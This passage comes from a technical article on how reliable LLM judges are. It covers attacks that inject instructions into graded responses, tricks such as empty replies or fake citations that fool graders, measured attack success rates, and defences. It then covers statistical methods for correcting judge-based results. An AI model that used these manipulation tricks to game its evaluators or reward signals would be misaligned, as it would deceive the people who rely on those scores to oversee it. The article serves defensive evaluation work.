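Auditing lowered accuracy in 13 of the 20 combinations of auditor and cue, which contradicts the paper's claim that auditing by a model from another family consistently helps. When answering alone, Kimi resisted three of the four cues best, but it was the worst auditor for two of them. With the majority cue, Kimi alone scored 87.5% and Qwen alone 83.0%, but Kimi auditing Qwen scored only 40.0%. A team therefore has to test the exact pair of models it plans to use.

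Wang and colleagues then chose the auditor by type of cue, using GLM-5 for user opinions and GPT-4o for the rest. This raised accuracy on held-out questions from 80.5% without an audit to 88.4%, but it requires knowing the type of bias in advance. Kimi answering alone averaged 88.6% over the four cues on the full set, so replacing the judge with Kimi would have worked about as well as auditing it, without the second call and longer wait.

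A second model may be more useful if it judges only the cases the first is unsure about. In Subramanian's tests on LLMBar, the decision model pplx-decider judged every pair and passed the 17% it was least sure of to Claude Opus 5.5. Together they were right 91.7% of the time, the same as Opus alone, at 21% of the cost. The right cut-off for passing cases on varies between tasks. On RewardBench 2, Jev passed nothing to Opus at the cut-off chosen for it. The second model also offers little protection against a manipulation that makes the first confidently wrong.

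### Responses that contain instructions

Developers usually defend against injected instructions by separating the response from the judge's own instructions. They can mark where the response begins and ends, or put a marker between its words so that every part of it looks different from the rest of the prompt. In the tests on résumés, even markers combined with a warning didn't protect every recent model.

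In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a framework for testing attacks and defences. Their main tests used 15 attacks on Openchat-3.5, a small open model far weaker than current frontier judges. The average attack success rate was still 61% when the prompt marked off the response, and 63% when it repeated the judge's instructions after the response. Splitting words into unusual fragments cut the rate to 17%, but an attack that combined several tricks still succeeded every time. The fragments can also make honest responses harder to judge.

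Filters that look for improbable text were no better than guessing at detecting manipulated responses. An LLM used as a detector caught 65% of them but also flagged about a third of the rest. If ten of 1,000 responses are manipulated, it would catch six or seven and wrongly flag about 330, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

The wording of the judge's prompt greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. Against Llama 3.1 8B, one attack succeeded 7% of the time with a plain prompt and 73% with one from Google. Against Mistral-7B, it succeeded 38% of the time with the plain prompt and 96% with the one from Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues then changed one part of the prompt at a time and kept the changes that made the attack less successful. On Openchat, three attacks succeeded an average of 6% of the time with the resulting prompt and 20% with Arena-Hard's. The search aimed only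 to lower attack success, so anyone copying the method should also check the judge's accuracy on honest responses.

Training the judge on examples that have fooled it takes more resources than the other defences. Zhao and colleagues, who found that judges accepted empty replies, retrained a small judge with 20,000 extra examples that contained only the opening of a solution, all labelled as wrong. It then accepted almost none of the empty replies. Such training may not protect against other tricks, since the specialised judge often accepted a single bracket.

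### Judges used in training

The 2026 paper *Rubric Dropout* describes a method that randomly leaves out some of a rubric's criteria during training. This is meant to stop the model from overfitting to a fixed rubric.

Randomly dropping criteria is unlikely to be enough alone. If the score is a simple average, dropout doesn't change a response's expected score. A trick that satisfies one criterion won't help when that criterion is missing, but it will raise the score more than usual when the criterion is present. A trick that satisfies most of the criteria will keep working. Dropout also can't add anything the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for false claims, so the developer still has to include criteria for correctness and conciseness.

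### Testing a defence against someone who knows about it

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail against someone who has studied it. An attacker who knows about a warning against fake citations, for example, can try a confident tone instead. Alibaba's commercial judge resisted the standard attacks when Li and colleagues tested it, but they changed its verdict by combining two methods. There is still little research on this. Al Masoud and colleagues searched 863 works for their survey of judge security and found only 45 to include.

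The tester should therefore know the judge's prompt and how the defence works, and should see the verdict after each attempt. The results should include the attack's success rate after one attempt and after a fixed, larger number of attempts, along with the defended judge's accuracy on honest responses that cite sources or discuss grading.

The remedies compare as follows, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

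| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Measured effect | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the bias | A known bias | 12 to 24 points on fake citations, −2 to +6 on other biases | A few words | Other biases, undue suspicion |
| Marking off the response | Injected instructions | 61% of attacks still succeeded on an older judge | A few words | Most attacks on weak judges |
| Length regression | Length bias in win rates | Range from changing length fell from 41 to 10 points | Almost none | Other biases, deserved credit for detail |
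| Rubric dropout | Overfitting to one rubric | Not comparable with the others | Almost none | Anything missing from the rubric |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Hasty verdicts | 0 to 13 points on LLMBar | Longer output | Many style biases |
| Both orders, averaged | Position bias | 2 to 6 points for a small judge | Twice the calls | All other biases |
| Self-criticism | Known biases | 20 of 21 results improved, by up to 15 points | At least twice the calls | Some fake citations |
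| Second-model auditor | Errors the auditor can spot | Worse than no audit in 13 of 20 combinations | A second call and a longer wait | Must be tested for each pair of models |
| Panel | Errors that differ between judges | From 80% to between 84% and 90% in the example | One call per judge | Shared errors |
| Reference answer | Wrong verdicts on checkable questions | 82% to 93% on JudgeBench, up from 67% to 85% | One strong model's answer per question | Wrong references, open-ended tasks |
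| Correction from human labels | Several biases at once | Bias down 46% to 64%, accuracy up 4.6 points | Often thousands of labels | Biases that raters share |
| Training on failures | Known tricks | Almost all empty replies rejected | Labelled examples and a training run | New tricks |

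## Correcting and reporting results that rest on a judge

Results from a judge that makes mistakes can still be accurate if someone measures the mistakes and corrects for them. The correction requires human ratings and can fail badly when the judge treats two systems differently.

### From the judge's rate to the true rate

Suppose a judge passes 30% of a system's responses. Estimating how many are really good takes two figures. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good responses that it passes, which earlier sections called recall. Its specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. Then:

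true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the estimated share of good responses is 0.10 / 0.70, or 14%. It is this low because more than half of the judge's passes are false positives. Of 1,000 responses, 143 are good and 857 are bad. The judge passes 300 in total, 129 of them good and 171 bad.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The judge above overstates every true rate below 67% and understates every rate above it, so uncorrected results make weak systems look better than they are and shrink the gaps between systems. In the earlier example of three systems whose gaps shrank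 from 20 points to 8, the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.70, and the formula recovers the true rates.

The safety audit described earlier corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. That removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful replies that the judge missed. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity as well corrects for both errors. In the example above, precision is 0.43, and 30% × 0.43 / 0.90 is again 14%. Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are, so a value measured on one set of replies may be wrong for another.

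### The uncertainty that correction adds

Sensitivity and specificity come from a human sample, and their own errors carry over into the result. Let *p* be the judge's pass rate on *n* responses and θ the corrected rate. Let *q*₁ be the sensitivity, measured on *m*₁ good responses, and *q*₀ the specificity, measured on *m*₀ bad ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

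If the judge marked 1,000 responses and people rated 100 good and 100 bad ones to measure its errors, the 95% margins are:

| Result | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate, uncorrected | 30% | 3 points |
| Corrected, with the error rates taken as exact | 14% | 4 points |
| Corrected, with uncertain error rates | 14% | 10 points |

Only the last row accurately reflects what the team knows. Having the judge mark a million responses would only cut the margin from 10.5 points to 9.7. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because most of the responses are bad. The same 200 ratings would give a margin of 8.8 points if they covered 160 bad responses and 40 good ones. Lee and colleagues suggest rating about ten of each kind first and using the results to calculate the best split. This is easiest with responses that already have labels, because otherwise the team can't tell which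 ones are bad before rating them.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad responses at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. In AICET's study of program feedback, sensitivity was above 96% and specificity below 25%. At exactly 96% and 25%, J is 0.21, and correction multiplies errors almost fivefold. The judge would pass 85.5% of responses from a system with a true rate of 50%, and 93.9% from one with a true rate of 90%.

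The formula can also give an impossible estimate. If the judge in the first example had passed only 15% of responses, the estimate would be −7%. A result far below zero suggests that the error rates came from responses unlike the ones being judged.

### When one pair of error rates isn't enough

Suppose system A is truly right 50% of the time and system B 45%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so its specificity is 0.80 on A's answers and only 0.60 on B's:

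| System | True rate | Judge's rate | Corrected with average error rates | Corrected with the system's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 41.7% | 50% |
| B | 45% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 45% |

The judge puts B ahead by 7.5 points. Using the average specificity of 0.70 for both systems increases B's false lead to 12.5 points. When the formula uses the same error rates for both systems, it divides the gap between them by J, which enlarges the gap and cannot change the order.

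Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The methods gave these estimates of its lead:

| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
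| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference (explained below) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

J was so close to zero, at 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, that correcting with separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to use. The method that correctly identified the better model still overstated its lead threefold, and its interval did not contain the true value.

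Comparing J for the two models gives some warning, but it can miss a large error. On maths questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant and the models were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge's errors also depended on who wrote the answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this by building the judge's error rates into the estimate, and it can let those rates differ between groups of responses.

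As an earlier example showed, a judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two systems in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on 90% of each system's responses, each pass rate could be off by up to 10 points, so the order is certain only if the true pass rates are more than 20 points apart.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems and built biases into the judges. A standard test should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. In one setting with yes/no verdicts, it did so about 37% of the time, even though the judge's kappa was 0.81. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, presumably because a consistent judge has little random noise to mask its bias. With unbiased judges, the rate stayed at 5%, but a team can't tell from an agreement statistic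 alone whether its judge is biased.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The judge marks a large set of responses, people rate a small random sample from the same source, and the judge's average error on that sample corrects its average on the large set:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − verdict) on the human sample

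Suppose a judge passes 62% of 10,000 responses. People rate another 200 and pass 108 of them, or 54%. The judge passes 126 of the same 200, or 63%, because it wrongly passes 24 and wrongly fails 6. It therefore overestimates the pass rate by 9 points on this sample, and subtracting 9 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 53%.

The margin of error is 5.3 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human ratings alone. Reaching 5.3 points without the judge would take about 340 human ratings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size, whereas the error-rate formula can be biased when its inputs are estimated from few ratings.

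A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone would. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method for scientific data, gives an example from measuring deforestation. Detecting the effect took 40 labels with a weak prediction model and 35 without it.

A weight λ on the judge fixes this. In the version given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the formula becomes:

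estimate = λ × judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − λ × verdict) on the human sample

A weight of 1 gives the plain method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, and the best weight never gives a wider margin than the human labels alone. In the example above, the best weight is about 0.71, which cuts the margin to 4.9 points.

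All this depends on choosing the responses for human rating at random, not from those that were flagged or disputed. They must also be separate from any items used to tune the judge's prompt. Arawjo considers it tuning even to read through the disagreements and adjust the prompt's wording, because the judge will then look better on those items than on new ones.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per system and reports no statistics for systems with fewer than 15. If the judge matches people on all 30 items, the formula puts its error rate at zero, though the real rate could be almost 10%. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to each system's sample, with judge errors in opposite directions, and disclosing the addition.

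Each system needs its own sample of human ratings, and telling close systems apart takes larger samples. For systems A and B above, 200 ratings each would leave a margin of about 8 points on the difference, even with the best weights and unlimited judge verdicts. Reducing the margin to 5 points, the size of the true gap, would take about 470 ratings per system, or about 760 without the judge. Having both systems answer the same questions can lower these numbers.

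Researchers disagree about which correction is better. Lee and colleagues favour the error-rate formula because prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the human-labelled sample has a different mix of good and bad responses from the set being judged. Fiedler favours prediction-powered inference because its precision falls less sharply when the judge is poor. The choice mostly depends on what labels are available. A team that can label a random sample of the responses it is reporting on should use prediction-powered inference. A team with only an older labelled set needs the error-rate formula, and should first check a few dozen new responses from each system to see whether the old error rates still look plausible.

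### How many human ratings a judge can save

The saving depends on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, ρ². If people rate *n* of *N* responses, their ratings are worth about this many:

effective number of ratings = *n* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

With 50 human ratings and 1,000 responses, a ρ² of 0.6 makes the ratings as informative as 116, while a ρ² of 0.2 makes them only as informative as 62. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about ρ², so a study that needs 100 labels would need about 60 if ρ² were 0.4. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, equivalent to a kappa of about 0.6, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2.

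Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on this saving when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. Their theorem assumes that:

- human labels and verdicts are both yes or no;
- people label a random sample of the responses;
- the method gives the right answer on average;
- the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

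Under these conditions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, no matter how many verdicts the judge supplies.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones. The judge agrees with the answer key on 90 answers, but half of its rejections are mistakes. Its ρ² is 0.44, so it saves at most 44% of the labels. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the key on 90 answers, but it would save no labels.

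In their experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the possible reduction in labels was usually below the limit. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to halving the labels needed for some models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the reduction was often much smaller. With yes/no verdicts, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the reduction, which then slightly exceeded half for Llama 3 70B too.

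The theorem doesn't depend on the age of the models, but its last assumption often fails. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from doubling the effective number of labels to quadrupling it. Checking can be much easier than answering, especially when the judge has a reference answer. The limit matters most for a new model that may be better than any available judge, on a task where judging is as hard as answering.

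### Google's audit guidance and later checks

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. First, the judge marks the same output several times, and large swings in its scores suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Next, the team compares the judge's verdicts with those of human experts using a chance-corrected statistic. Finally, the team uses several judges, either giving each one a single criterion or having at least two models mark the same output.

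This is a sensible minimum, but passing all three parts doesn't make the judge's pass rate accurate. Arawjo's simulations show that even a high agreement figure can be very misleading. Google also suggests that agreement between models can help detect a decline in quality without immediate human review. That works only if the models make different mistakes, as with any panel. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

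A check on a judge also goes out of date. Scale's *smoothing out llm variance* reports that results from the same judge-based test changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. A team that compares today's score with last month's may therefore be measuring a change in the judge. Saving the old responses and judging them again in the same session as the new ones is safer.

When the judge model is updated, the team must recalculate the error rates, because the old ones were measured on the previous version. This requires no new human labels, since the team can run the new version on responses that people have already rated. Evaluating a new system does require new labels, because people have to rate some of its responses. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the related question of whether judges trained for the task stay reliable as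 the models they judge change.

Netflix uses an LLM judge to screen AI-written explanations of why it recommends a title, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026). A trial produced several hundred thousand of these explanations a week. To check the judge, people rate about 300 items each week. If the judge's ratings have drifted from theirs, Netflix recalibrates it, and a person must approve any change to its criteria. At 90% agreement, a sample of 300 has a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points, so one week's ratings can reveal a sudden failure, but a slow drift will show only over several weeks.

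### What a report should disclose

Few reports give readers enough to check a judge-based result. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Arawjo and Fiedler both offer checklists that cover most of the statistical items below. Resistance to manipulation needs separate tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for testing a judge's reliability.

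| What to disclose | How a reader can use it |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact version, settings and full prompt | Confirm that the team tested the judge it used, and look for wording that could tilt verdicts |
| The human sample: who rated, how many items per system, and how the team chose them | Check that the sample was random and separate from the items used for tuning |
| The matched human baseline | See whether the judge falls short of a person or the task is hard for everyone |
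| Sensitivity and specificity for each system, with margins | Correct the headline figures, and see whether the judge is more lenient towards one system |
| The correction method and the final margin | Check that the margin includes the uncertainty from the human sample |
| Results of edit and injection tests, including on honest responses | Decide how far to trust scores when the writer had a reason to influence the judge |
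| The date of the last check | Find out whether the judge or the systems have changed since |

Suppose a company reports that its model passed 71% of tasks and a rival's passed 68%, according to a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time. If that agreement holds for both models, each pass rate could still be up to 15 points too high or too low, so the 3-point lead is very weak evidence that the company's model is better. It would be most useful if the company also published, for each model, how often the judge passes responses that people would fail and how often it fails responses that people would pass. A reader could then quickly correct both pass rates.

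If it doesn't, the reader can ask for a random sample of responses from both models and have people rate them. A few dozen ratings are too few to tell whether a 3-point gap is real, but they may be enough to show that the judge is far more lenient towards one model. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the checks look bad. Here, the company could say only that this version of the judge passed its model slightly more often.
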